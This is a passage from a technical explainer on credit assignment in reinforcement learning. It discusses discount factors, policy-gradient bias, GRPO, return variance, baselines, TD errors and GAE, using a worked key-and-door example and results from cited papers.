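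Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar benefit in learners that have no model of the environment. They studied critics that learn by bootstrapping. After moving from state $s$ to $s'$, such a critic changes its estimate $\hat V(s)$ in proportion to the gap $r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$. If the problem's own discount factor is $\gamma_e$, simple algebra turns this gap into

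$$\frac{\gamma}{\gamma_e}\left[\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}\,r + \gamma_e \hat V(s') - \hat V(s) - \frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\hat V(s)\right]$$

Apart from rescaling, this is the update for the larger factor $\gamma_e$ plus a term that pulls $\hat V(s)$ towards zero. Lowering $\gamma$ is therefore equivalent to penalising the square of every value estimate, with weight $(\gamma_e - \gamma)/2\gamma$. Such penalties are a standard way to stop a model from fitting noise.

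Reducing $\gamma$ from 0.999 to 0.99 corresponds to a penalty weight of only about 0.0045. But the penalty applies at every step between the choice and the door, and over 200 steps it reduces the door's value at the choice from 4.09 to 0.67. The effect is strongest for the most distant rewards.

In small grid worlds, Amit and colleagues found that a lower $\gamma$ made value estimates considerably more accurate when data was scarce. They then trained simulated robots for at most 200,000 time steps and judged them by their undiscounted return. A $\gamma$ of about 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps, and a lower $\gamma$ was generally better with less data. The results varied a good deal between robots.

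An ordinary penalty on the critic's parameters gave similar gains in the grid worlds. When the critic stores a separate value for each state and sees all states equally often, this penalty is equivalent to lowering $\gamma$, apart from a rescaling of rewards and step sizes, so it also shortens the horizon even if the designers leave $\gamma$ unchanged.

Amit and colleagues also found that a lower $\gamma$ helped most when the environment mixed slowly, meaning that earlier states affected the agent's state for a long time. They cite a 2001 result by Kakade that discounting causes less bias when mixing is fast. So a shorter horizon tends to distort the agent's choices most in the same environments where it reduces noise most.

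One compromise is to start with a small $\gamma$ and raise it during training, as OpenAI did in 2018 for its system for the video game Dota 2. This fits the finding that a longer horizon works better with more data. In the key example, though, the learner might spend the early phase learning to take the coin, and then have few episodes with the key to learn from once $\gamma$ was large enough.

### A large enough gamma exists, but nobody knows what it is

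David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a critical discount factor, above which the best discounted policy is also the best in the long run. This is because only finitely many policies choose one fixed action in each state, and the difference in value between any two of them is a ratio of polynomials in $\gamma$, which changes sign only finitely many times. Above the last sign change, the same policy remains best as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In the key example, the only change is at $\gamma = 0.992$.

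Calculating that number requires knowing both rewards and the delay between them. A learner doesn't start with this information, and much of the purpose of credit assignment is to find it. If the door were 2,000 steps away, the critical value would be 0.9992, and an agent that had never connected the key with the door could not tell the two houses apart.

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one of two obstacles to using Blackwell's result. The other is that most algorithms for learning discounted values become less stable as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so designers can't choose an extremely large $\gamma$ to be safe.

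### The case against discounting in endless tasks

Naik and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection about tasks that never end, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre. Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's in *every* state. Such a policy always exists if the agent can choose its action separately in each state. But a neural network usually can't represent every policy, so improving its behaviour in one state may make it worse in another. Two policies may then each be better in some states, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

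The obvious remedy is to average the values over states. Suppose each state counts in proportion to the time the agent spends there in the long run, and let $\bar r$ be the policy's average reward per step. If the starting state comes from this long-run distribution, so does every later state, and the expected reward at each step is $\bar r$. The average discounted value is then

$$\bar r + \gamma \bar r + \gamma^2 \bar r + \dots = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}$$

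In a continuing task, if each policy is scored by averaging its discounted value over the states it visits in the long run, $\gamma$ multiplies every score by the same number and doesn't affect which policy is best. One could average over the starting states instead, but the agent may never return to them. Naik and colleagues conclude that designers should maximise the average reward directly.

Discounting can still do harm in ordinary algorithms, which choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state separately. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with an endless task in which the agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps. Such an algorithm takes the 1 when $\gamma$ is small and switches to the 2 when $\gamma$ reaches around 0.85.

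The objection doesn't apply directly to episodic tasks, as Naik and colleagues acknowledge, because the total reward of an episode already ranks all policies. But they argue that tasks with extremely long episodes are effectively endless.

### An update that may have no objective

Tasks with episodes have a different problem. The correct gradient of the expected discounted return $J_\gamma$ contains the discount twice, once inside the action-value and once outside it:

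$$\nabla_\theta J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, Q^\pi_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Most implementations leave out the outer $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, including it would shrink the update for an action at step 200 to 13% of its size without the factor. Nota and Thomas proved that the shortened formula need not be the gradient of any function.

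In their proof, the agent first chooses whether to continue or stop. If it continues, it makes one more choice, which gives a reward of 1 or 0. Let $p_1$ be the probability of continuing and $p_2$ the probability of then choosing the reward, each with its own parameter. Writing $p_1'$ and $p_2'$ for the derivatives, the shortened formula gives the updates

$$F_1 = \gamma\, p_1'\, p_2, \qquad F_2 = p_1\, p_2'$$

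If $F_1$ and $F_2$ were the slopes of a single function, the derivative of $F_1$ with respect to the second parameter would equal the derivative of $F_2$ with respect to the first. The former is $\gamma p_1' p_2'$ and the latter is $p_1' p_2'$, so they are equal only when $\gamma = 1$.

This does no harm here, because both updates still point towards the reward. In another of their examples, the agent makes two choices that matter, and a single parameter sets the probability of action $a$ over action $b$ in both. In the first choice, $a$ gives 1 and $b$ gives −1. In the second, $a$ gives −2 followed later by 100, while $b$ gives 2 followed later by −100. Always choosing $a$ is best, with a total of 99. At $\gamma = 0$, however, the shortened formula uses only the immediate rewards and gives both choices full weight. These rewards favour $b$ by 4 in the second choice and $a$ by only 2 in the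 first, so the agent learns to choose $b$ and gets −99.

The full formula at $\gamma = 0$ would have given the second choice no weight, and the undiscounted formula would have included the 100. Either would have led to $a$. The shortened formula leads to the policy with the lowest possible discounted return and total reward. Nota and Thomas chose $\gamma = 0$ for simplicity, but say that similar examples exist at 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough.

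They also examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight left out the outer discount, and only one of the original papers pointed this out. Their theorem doesn't cover all of these algorithms as they run in practice. PPO, for example, improves a temporary objective computed from a fixed batch of data, and that objective can have a well-defined gradient.

The shortened formula generally works well in practice, but Nota and Thomas consider it an open question why. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* treats it as a biased approximation to the undiscounted gradient. This view fits how designers usually think of $\gamma$, but it does not remove the bias, and the key example shows how large that bias can be. In that example, the choice comes at step 0, where the outer discount is 1, so restoring the discount would change nothing.

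### What language-model training does

When a language model gets one outcome reward for a whole response, developers commonly don't discount within the response. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model writes a group of responses to the same problem. Each response receives an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average reward, with the difference divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the response gets this advantage, so in effect $\gamma = 1$.

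Per-token discounting would be hard to use for long responses. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the first token of a 30,000-token solution would receive about a ten-trillionth of the final reward. In a 131,000-token episode, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.999995 for the first token to receive half of the reward.

Discounting would also favour short answers. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, a correct answer is worth 0.95 at the first token if it takes 500 tokens and 0.05 if it takes 30,000. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) reports poor results from an explicit penalty on length. In one run, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after 10 training steps.

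Some multi-turn systems do discount rewards from one turn to the next. Baronio and colleagues trained Kevin, a model that writes CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. After each turn, Kevin receives test results and timings and tries again. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a reference program.

Baronio and colleagues first tried two simple ways of assigning credit. Giving each turn only its own score, which amounts to $\gamma = 0$, failed to reward early attempts that led to fast kernels later. Giving every turn the best score of the episode ignored what each turn had contributed. They settled on something in between, in which each turn receives its own score plus the discounted scores of later turns:

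$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

They also tried a version that takes the largest discounted score instead of the sum, and tested both at $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.8$. The sum with $\gamma = 0.4$ did worse on the first turn but improved most over eight turns. With fewer turns, the maximum with $\gamma = 0.8$ did better. For the final training run, they used four turns and the sum with $\gamma = 0.4$.

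This setting strongly favours early success. Suppose the model can write a safe kernel that matches the reference speed in all four turns, scoring 1.3 each time. The first turn then receives $1.3 \times 1.624 \approx 2.1$. If the model instead tries an ambitious approach that fails in the first turn and works in the other three, those three kernels must run about 3.1 times as fast as the reference for the first turn to receive as much credit. Without discounting, 1.4 times as fast would be enough. Baronio and colleagues judge an episode by its fastest kernel, and by that standard any kernel faster than the reference would justify the failed attempt.

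Even so, on 100 new tasks, with 16 attempts of eight turns each, the best kernels from the model trained over several turns averaged 1.10 times the reference speed, compared with 0.85 for a version trained on single turns. Both versions solved 82% of the tasks. This comparison shows the value of training over several turns, but it doesn't isolate the effect of $\gamma$.

The comparison of discount factors covered only two values and at most eight turns, so it provides little evidence about longer tasks. At $\gamma = 0.4$, a success ten turns later keeps about one ten-thousandth of its weight, which would be far too little for software agents that work for 64 turns.

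## Noisy returns and the shortcuts taken to reduce the noise

Designers often shorten the horizon because long returns are noisy. The most direct method, Monte Carlo credit, instead credits each action with all the reward that follows it until the episode ends, and averages over many episodes. This is correct on average because $Q^\pi$ is the average return after an action. Any single return is noisy, though, because it also includes the effects of everything else that happened later.

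### What the noise costs

In the key example, each apple has a variance of 1, so the 200 apples give the return a variance of 200, whichever item the agent took. Suppose the learner has $n$ episodes with each item. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one return, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$. For the true difference $\Delta$ to be two standard errors, the learner needs

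$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{8 \times 200}{4^2} = 100$$

episodes with each item. A learner that looks only at the immediate reward sees the coin's gain of 1 after trying each item once.

The number of episodes needed rises in proportion to the number of apples, so 1,000 apples would require 500 episodes with each item. It rises faster as the effect shrinks. If the door gave 3 instead of 5, the key's lead would fall from 4 to 2, and the learner would need 400 episodes with each item for the original number of apples.

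Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment in *RUDDER*. The agent's first action puts it on one of two tracks, and then it moves at random between "charged" and "neutral" states. The reward at the end depends on the number of charged states visited, which averages out, plus a bonus for the right first action. A Monte Carlo learner needed an average of about 10,900 episodes with a 10-step delay and about 73,200 with a 50-step delay. Learning time therefore grew almost sevenfold when the delay grew fivefold, not far from the proportional growth the formula predicts.

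They also proved a theorem about how many estimates a single source of noise affects. The variance of an action's return is the variance that arises at that step plus the average variance of the return from the next step onward. Without discounting, this noise does not shrink as it propagates backward, so it affects the estimates for every earlier state from which the agent might reach the noisy one.

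The theorem assumes that there is no discounting, that each state belongs to one time step, that states at successive steps are connected at random, and that only one state at step $k$ is noisy. To simplify slightly, let every step have $N$ possible states, each with $c$ predecessors on average. If the noise affects $n_t$ states at step $t$, the expected number one step earlier is

$$n_{t-1} = N\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{c}{N}\right)^{n_t}\right]$$

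With $N = 1{,}000$ and $c = 3$, the numbers of noisy estimates at successive steps back in time are 1, 3, 9, 27, 77, 206, 462, 750 and 895, levelling off at about 940. The total therefore grows exponentially with the delay at first, then linearly once the noise reaches nearly every state. In a grid world with delays of 5 to 30 steps, Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that the number of estimates with a variance above a fixed threshold grew exponentially.

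The theorem gives the number of affected estimates, but some may be affected only slightly, because the noise contributes to each estimate in proportion to the chance of reaching the noisy state. The theorem also doesn't show whether an estimate will be too high or too low. In the grid world, the variance of each estimate fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples, as expected for errors that average out.

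### Credit by luck

When an episode gets a single outcome reward, actions that didn't affect the outcome also get credit or blame. Suppose a language model writes eight answers to a problem, four right and four wrong, and restates the question in half of them, with no effect on whether they are right. GRPO gives every token in the right answers an advantage of +1 and every token in the wrong ones an advantage of −1, including the tokens that restate the question.

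The habit can be distributed among the eight answers in 256 equally likely ways. It is equally common in right and wrong answers in 70 of them, more common in right answers in 93, and more common in wrong answers in the other 93. Training on one such group therefore has a 36% chance of strengthening the habit and the same chance of weakening it.

A model has many habits like this. If it had 1,000 independent ones, on average about 363 would look helpful in any one group, and about four would seem to explain success perfectly because they appeared in every right answer in that group and no wrong one.

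Over many groups, the updates to a useless habit's probability average zero, but they don't cancel exactly, so the habit's frequency drifts at random. The drift slows as the habit becomes nearly universal or nearly absent, because a group provides no contrast to learn from when all or none of its eight answers share the habit. A useless habit that becomes common by chance can therefore stay common for a long time.

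A habit is equally likely to get undeserved credit wherever it occurs in the answer. Restating the question at the start, for example, is as likely to get it as adding a polite remark at the end, even though the remark comes right before the reward.

### Why noise alone doesn't favour near events

Delay makes returns noisy, and the noise makes distant causes hard to detect, but it doesn't follow that the learner will settle on near ones. The learner may instead have no preference, or a random one.

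Suppose the timing of the rewards is swapped, so that the better item gives its 5 immediately and the other gives its 1 at the door. The total returns have the same distribution as before. A Monte Carlo learner that compares one episode of each item still picks the worse one 42% of the time, because it uses only the sum of the rewards, not their order. A learner that uses only immediate rewards always chose wrongly before the swap and now always chooses correctly.

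Another task from Arjona-Medina and colleagues has immediate and delayed rewards but no noise in the return. If the agent makes the correct first two moves on a grid, it loses 50 at once and gains 150 at the end. Any other two moves bring 50 at once and nothing later. The remaining moves are random and don't affect the return. Arjona-Medina et al. point out that Monte Carlo estimates solve this task very quickly. Methods that pass reward information back from later estimates initially value the correct move at about 100 less than the alternatives, because the immediate rewards are −50 and 50.

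So if a learner favors events that are close in time, something other than noise must cause that bias. The two main candidates are the methods designers use to reduce the noise and the point at which learning stops.

### Remedies that tilt the learner

The formula for $n$ also applies when the learner replaces the full return with something less noisy. The table shows the results for the key example, where a negative lead means that the coin is ahead.

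| What the learner averages | Variance | Key's lead | Episodes with each item for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full return | 200 | +4 | 100 |
| Return discounted at 0.995 | 86 | +0.83 | about 990 |
| Return discounted at 0.99 | 48 | −0.33 | about 3,550 |
| Reward up to the tenth apple | 10 | −1 | 80 |
| Immediate reward only | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Cutting off the return after ten apples reduces its variance by a factor of 20. After 80 episodes with each item, the learner then becomes wrongly confident that the coin is better. The full return would have shown that the key is better, but only after more episodes.

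Discounting does surprisingly badly. A discount factor of 0.99 removes three quarters of the variance, but it reduces the door's reward even more. After 100 episodes with each item, the discounted learner prefers the coin about 63% of the time, compared with 2% for the undiscounted one. At 0.995, the discounted learner eventually ranks the items correctly, but it needs about ten times as many episodes as the undiscounted one.

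Bootstrapping from a critic's predictions can remove the noise completely. With the critic that couldn't see which item the agent held, the coin always comes out ahead by 1, whereas with an accurate critic the key would always be ahead by 4. The bias toward near events comes from errors in the critic's predictions, so bootstrapping doesn't necessarily favour those events.

Bootstrapping does not always speed up learning, either. In the experiment with the two tracks, Arjona-Medina and colleagues also tested Q-learning, which bootstraps. It needed about six times as many episodes as Monte Carlo with a delay of 10 steps, and about eight times as many with a delay of 40.

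### Stopping too early

Stopping training early could also favour near events if the learner discovers them first. A Monte Carlo learner in the key example doesn't discover the coin first, because the coin's reward of 1 is part of the same noisy total as the door's 5 and is just as hard to detect. After ten episodes with each item, the learner wrongly prefers the coin 26% of the time and correctly prefers the key 74% of the time, so stopping then leaves many agents with the wrong item but doesn't favour the coin.

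The claim is more plausible for decisions late in the episode. Suppose there is a gem worth 1 on the porch, and picking it up has no other effect. If each action gets credit only for later rewards, the apples collected earlier add no noise to the gem's credit. The remaining noise comes from the door, which gives 5 or 0 with equal probability, a variance of 6.25. The learner needs $8 \times 6.25 / 1^2 = 50$ episodes with the gem and 50 without. This is half as many as it needs for the key, although the choice of the key matters four times as much. An agent that stops training at that point may reliably pick up the gem while still choosing badly at the start.

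This holds only if an action's credit excludes earlier rewards. If every action received the total for the whole episode, as in GRPO, the apples would add noise to the gem's credit too, and the learner would need about 1,630 episodes in both cases.

More training would fix these mistakes as long as the agent kept trying both options. But if its probability of taking the key has fallen to 1%, it needs about 10,000 more episodes to collect 100 with the key. With full returns, bad luck can push the probability this low, but the agent is more likely to settle on taking the key through good luck.

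The danger is greater when a shortcut has biased the early estimates. A critic may undervalue the key only because the door's reward has not yet propagated back to the first choice. If the agent stops exploring before that happens, it will keep preferring the nearer payoff, even though the critic's estimate would eventually have been correct.

### The umbrella tests

Delay and distraction usually occur together, but *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) separates them in a pair of tests. The suite, bsuite, is a collection of small experiments, each designed to test a particular ability.

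In the umbrella tests, the agent sees a weather forecast and decides in its first action whether to take an umbrella. Its later actions don't matter, and it receives a reward at the end if that first choice was right. According to *Automatic tuning of hyper-parameters of reinforcement learning algorithms using Bayesian optimization* (2021), which used the same tests, each state includes whether the agent needs an umbrella, whether it has one, how many steps remain, and some random features.

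One test varies the length of the journey from 1 to 100 steps. The other keeps the length fixed and varies the number of irrelevant features from 1 to 100. With more features, it is more likely that one will match the rewards by chance. The agent has 1,000 episodes in each setting, and its score ranges from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the best possible.

Osband and colleagues report that DQN, which bootstraps its action-values with a neural network, did "quite well on credit assignment". A version of DQN designed to explore better did about the same. An actor-critic with a recurrent network, which can remember earlier observations, typically did worse than both except on tests of memory. DQN's success suggests that bootstrapping can work when the state includes the relevant information. Every state in these tests includes whether the agent has the umbrella, the kind of information the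 blind critic lacked.

That verdict covers the whole credit assignment category, which includes other tests, so it doesn't separate the effect of delay from that of distraction. The umbrella tests also give no immediate reward for leaving the umbrella at home. Because bsuite measures only behaviour, an agent that wrongly credited the last few steps could get the same poor score as one that had learned nothing. Adding a small immediate reward for leaving the umbrella behind, and then swapping the timing of the two rewards, would show whether an agent wrongly favours whichever reward comes sooner.

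### Gradient noise in longer episodes

For language-model agents, the outcome reward is often just 1 for success and 0 for failure. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that the variance of the final return after a given action can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. This growth can't last long with a pass-or-fail reward, whose variance is at most ¼. At that maximum, the earlier formula becomes $n = 2/\Delta^2$. Detecting an action that raises the success rate by 10 percentage points then takes 200 episodes with the action and 200 without it, and detecting one that raises it by 1 point takes 20,000 of each. If success depends on many small decisions, the learner's main difficulty is the small effect of each one.

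Another reason the gradient gets noisier with length is that the basic estimate multiplies the outcome by a sum with one term for each token. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, compare this sum to a random walk, whose variance grows with the number of steps. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason, it often improved for hundreds of training steps before the gradient surged and performance collapsed. They attribute the surge to high gradient variance.

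Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured how gradient noise changes with episode length, though in simulated control tasks and not in language-model agents. Their noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient estimate from one episode divided by the squared length of the average estimate. For GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, they found:

| Actions per episode | Pendulum (balancing a pole) | HalfCheetah (a running robot) |
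|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 144 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 |

Noise rose with length in both tasks, though much more slowly after 25 actions. The Pendulum training runs used different batch sizes, so the Pendulum rows are only roughly comparable.

Wei and colleagues also give a formula for how closely the estimate from a batch of $B$ episodes points in the direction of the true gradient:

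$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

A cosine of 1 means a perfect match. $c$ is the cosine the estimate would reach with unlimited data, and it is 1 for this version of GRPO. With 1,024 episodes of HalfCheetah, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.94 at 5 actions and 0.45 at 200. Larger batches reduce the noise term but can't raise the cosine above $c$.

In HalfCheetah, every estimator that bootstrapped from a critic had a lower $c$ than GRPO at every checkpoint from update 500 onwards, and these estimators were less noisy than GRPO in 66 of 90 comparisons. This supports the claim that a method that reduces noise can leave an error that more data won't remove. It doesn't show that the error favours near events, because $c$ measures only the error's size.

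Wei and colleagues compared batch sizes for language-model agents rather than measuring how noise changes with episode length. They trained a model on computer-terminal tasks of up to 64 turns, with and without a critic. The critic helped by up to 5.9 percentage points with batches of 128 and 512 episodes, and the methods tied at 2,048. On single-turn mathematics problems, GRPO, which has no critic, caught up with the same two critic settings at batch sizes of 256 and 1,024. Longer episodes may therefore need larger batches, but the tasks differ in many other ways, and each terminal result comes from a single training run.

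Larger batches reduce noise without adding bias, but they take more compute. In the terminal tasks, training with a critic on batches of 128 took an estimated 91 GPU-hours and matched GRPO on batches of 512, which took 342. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running language-model agents, finds that researchers mostly respond to uninformative outcome rewards by creating signals for individual steps.

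## Learned value functions as baselines and as substitutes for the return

A learned value function can reduce noise without larger batches. It can serve as a baseline, which the learner subtracts from the observed return, or as a bootstrapped critic, whose predictions replace rewards the agent has not yet received. The two uses are easy to confuse because the same network often does both in a single formula. However, a bad baseline only makes learning noisier, while a bad bootstrapped prediction changes what the policy learns to do.

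### Why a bad baseline adds noise but no new target

Suppose the learner subtracts some function of the state, $b(s)$, from the return before it updates the policy. In state $s$, this changes the expected update by $-b(s)$ times

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

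The action probabilities sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof does not require $b(s)$ to be accurate.

In the key example, with the half-and-half policy, one episode gives an update of $\tfrac12(G-b)$ if the agent took the key and $-\tfrac12(G-b)$ if it took the coin. The average is 1 for every $b$, but the noise varies:

| Baseline | Average update | Variance of the update from one episode |
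|---|---|---|
| 0 (no baseline) | 1 | 52 |
| 3 (the true value) | 1 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 2,402 |

A learner with a badly chosen baseline of 100 still learns to take the key, but it needs about 48 times as many episodes to estimate the update equally well.

Subtracting the true value hardly reduces the variance here, because nearly all the noise comes from apples the agent picks after the choice. A baseline can only remove variation that the state predicts. If every episode began with an extra reward of 100, the variance without a baseline would be about 2,700, and subtracting the new average of 103 would bring it back to 50.

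A baseline also does nothing to correct a flawed outcome reward, such as a coin that pays 10 by mistake.

### The dispute over action-dependent baselines

The proof fails if the baseline depends on the action. Suppose the learner subtracts the true average return for each action, 5 for the key and 1 for the coin. The expected update is then zero, and the agent learns nothing. Adding back the term $\sum_a b(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, which here equals $5 \times \tfrac14 - 1 \times \tfrac14 = 1$, restores the correct update.

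Several papers proposed baselines that depend on both state and action, and reported much lower variance without bias. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) broke the variance down into its sources and found that, on common benchmark tasks, learned baselines of this kind did not reduce it more than a state-only baseline. They traced the reported gains to subtle differences between the earlier papers' code and their published methods.

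The key example suggests why an action-dependent baseline may gain little. When the agent takes the key half the time, the variance is 50 with either kind of baseline. When it takes the key 90% of the time, the action-dependent baseline lowers the variance from 18.9 to 18. The remaining variance comes from the apples, which neither baseline can predict.

A proof that a method is unbiased applies to its formula, but the code may not implement that formula. A higher score is also weak evidence that the method works for the stated reason. Tucker and colleagues settled the question by measuring the variance directly.

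### How a critic's errors become the policy's aims

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, is the usual name for the bootstrapped updates described earlier. The gap that drives them is the TD error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

and each update moves $\hat V(s_t)$ by $\alpha\,\delta_t$, where $\alpha$ is a step size between 0 and 1. A positive TD error means that things look better than the critic predicted one step earlier.

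The TD error can also serve as the credit for the action. Let $e(s) = \hat V(s) - V^\pi(s)$ be the critic's error in state $s$. The average credit for action $a$ is then

$$A^\pi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(s_{t+1}) \mid s,a\big] - e(s)$$

The last term depends only on the current state, so it acts as an error in a baseline and cancels on average. The middle term depends on where the action leads, so it does not cancel. Arjona-Medina and colleagues derive the same bias for action-values. Without discounting, if the critic overrates a state by 3, the credit for every action that leads there is 3 too high, and the policy learns to go there.

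Further training corrects some of these errors, because the critic gets more data about an overrated state each time the policy visits it. With a step size of 0.1 and accurate predictions for the states that follow, 22 visits remove 90% of the error. Further training does not correct errors in a process reward model that stays fixed while the policy trains.

An accurate critic handles long delays very well. In the key example without discounting, the critic predicts 3 before the choice, 5 after taking the key and 0 after taking the coin. The TD error at the choice is therefore $0 + 5 - 3 = 2$ for the key, 200 steps before its reward arrives, and $1 + 0 - 3 = -2$ for the coin. These are exactly the true advantages. The TD error is zero at the porch and the door because the critic already predicted what happens there.

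### Eligibility traces and generalised advantage estimation

Eligibility traces let a single TD error update many earlier states. Each state has a trace, a number that grows by 1 when the agent visits the state and is multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$ at every step, where $\lambda$ is a parameter between 0 and 1. In another version, a visit sets the trace to 1 instead of adding 1. At each step, the learner adds $\alpha\,\delta_t$ times each state's trace to that state's value.

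This assigns credit by recency. A state last visited $k$ steps ago gets a weight of $(\gamma\lambda)^k$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, an unexpected reward at the door changes the value of the porch, one step earlier, with a weight of 0.95. The weight is 0.006 for the state 100 steps earlier and 0.000035 for the choice 200 steps earlier. The weight does not depend on whether a state mattered, so early in training a near predictor such as the porch gets far more credit than the key.

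Generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, applies the same weights to the policy's credit:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the credit is the TD error alone. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, all the intermediate predictions cancel in pairs and leave $G_t - \hat V(s_t)$, the full return minus a baseline. The parameter $\lambda$ therefore moves the critic gradually from one use to the other. At $\gamma = 1$, the critic's errors contribute

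$$-e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\big[e(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\,e(s_{t+2}) + \lambda^2 e(s_{t+3}) + \dots\big]$$

The first term is again a harmless baseline error. The rest is a weighted average of the errors in later states, and at $\lambda = 0.95$ the next 20 steps have 64% of the weight.

At this setting, a prediction error of 5 at the door adds only 0.0002 to the key's credit. The rest of the credit has to reach the key through the critic's value estimates, and this can fail in at least two ways.

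### When the news travels slowly

The earlier estimate that the door's reward takes 200 key episodes to reach the choice assumed a critic that starts all its values at zero, learns with $\lambda = 0$, and replaces the old value at each update. Such a learner can't average out noise, so designers use smaller steps, such as $\alpha = 0.1$.

Leaving out the apples' noise, write $v_k$ for the critic's prediction $k$ steps before the reward, with $v_0 = 5$ for the reward itself. Each key episode changes the predictions by

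$$v_k \leftarrow 0.9\,v_k + 0.1\,v_{k-1}$$

After $n$ episodes, $v_k/5$ equals the probability of at least $k$ successes in $n$ trials that each have a 10% chance of success. The prediction at the choice therefore reaches half of its final value after about $200/0.1 = 2{,}000$ key episodes. It rises fairly abruptly, from 1% of its final value after 1,700 episodes to 98% after 2,300. Until about episode 1,890, the coin has the higher predicted value.

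Arjona-Medina and colleagues make a stronger claim, that TD learning needs exponentially many updates to correct its bias when rewards are delayed. They prove that a state $i$ steps before the end gets its first update no earlier than episode $i$, and that this update equals the reward times $\alpha^{i+1}$. But the size of the first update doesn't determine how many updates the critic needs in total. In the key example, the first update to the prediction at the choice is around $5 \times 0.1^{200}$, but later updates are much larger, and the prediction is nearly correct after 2,300 episodes.

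The disagreement comes from different assumptions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues accept that the slowdown is milder with a fixed step size on a single fixed path, and they describe it as "superquadratic". The 2,000 episodes here contain about 400,000 updates, a number that grows with the square of the delay. They cite an earlier proof of exponential slowness for a learner that uses a step size of $1/n$ at its $n$th update, which makes each estimate the average of all its targets so far, including the early zeros. On the same chain, each extra step of delay multiplies the number of episodes this learner needs by about 2.7. It needs about 9,000 episodes for a delay of ten steps, compared with 100 at a fixed step size of 0.1.

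Their own concern is with agents that take random paths, which do slow the backward spread of information about the reward. If each step had ten equally likely states, the agent would visit each state in only one episode out of ten, and the information would need about 20,000 episodes to travel 200 steps. That number is still proportional to the delay, but it becomes exponential if the number of distinct states grows exponentially with the delay, as it can when each state is a complete history. The modest growth of Q-learning's handicap in their two-track experiment doesn't look exponential either.

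The second part of their theorem also describes a single update, this time with eligibility traces, whose weights decay exponentially with the delay. With $\lambda = 0.95$, each update draws on predictions about 20 steps ahead on average, so information about the reward has to pass from one prediction to another about 11 times instead of 200. This takes roughly 110 key episodes at a step size of 0.1.

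### When the critic cannot tell two states apart

More data eventually fixes slow propagation, but it does not help the critic described earlier, whose input omits the item in the agent's hand. Under the half-and-half policy, this critic predicts 2.5 after either choice, so one-step credit is higher by 1 for the coin than for the other choice, no matter how long training lasts.

GAE helps only if $\lambda$ is very close to 1. At the door, the TD error is $5 - 2.5 = 2.5$ with the key and $0 - 2.5 = -2.5$ with the coin. These reach the choice with weight $\lambda^{200}$, so the key's lead over the coin is

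$$-1 + 5\lambda^{200}$$

This is positive only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.992, the same threshold as for the discount factor. When the critic can't distinguish the two branches, $\lambda$ acts like a discount factor even though $\gamma = 1$. At the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, the agent prefers the coin whenever the door is more than 31 steps away.

The critic's squared error, the usual measure of its quality, would not reveal the problem. As the agent shifts to the coin, the critic's prediction falls towards zero, which is correct in more and more episodes. The squared error due to the missing item drops from 6.25 when the agent takes the key half the time to 0.25 when it takes the key 1% of the time, while the average return falls from 3 to 1.04. If the learner used this critic only as a baseline, the full returns would still favour the key.

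### How accurate critics are in language models

For a language model working on a mathematics problem, the state is the entire text so far, so the critic's input omits nothing. The critic may still fail to distinguish promising text from hopeless text. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) checked this for PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that trains a critic and uses GAE. They had the model finish partial solutions 256 times each and used the share of correct answers as the true value. The standard error of that share is at most about 0.03.

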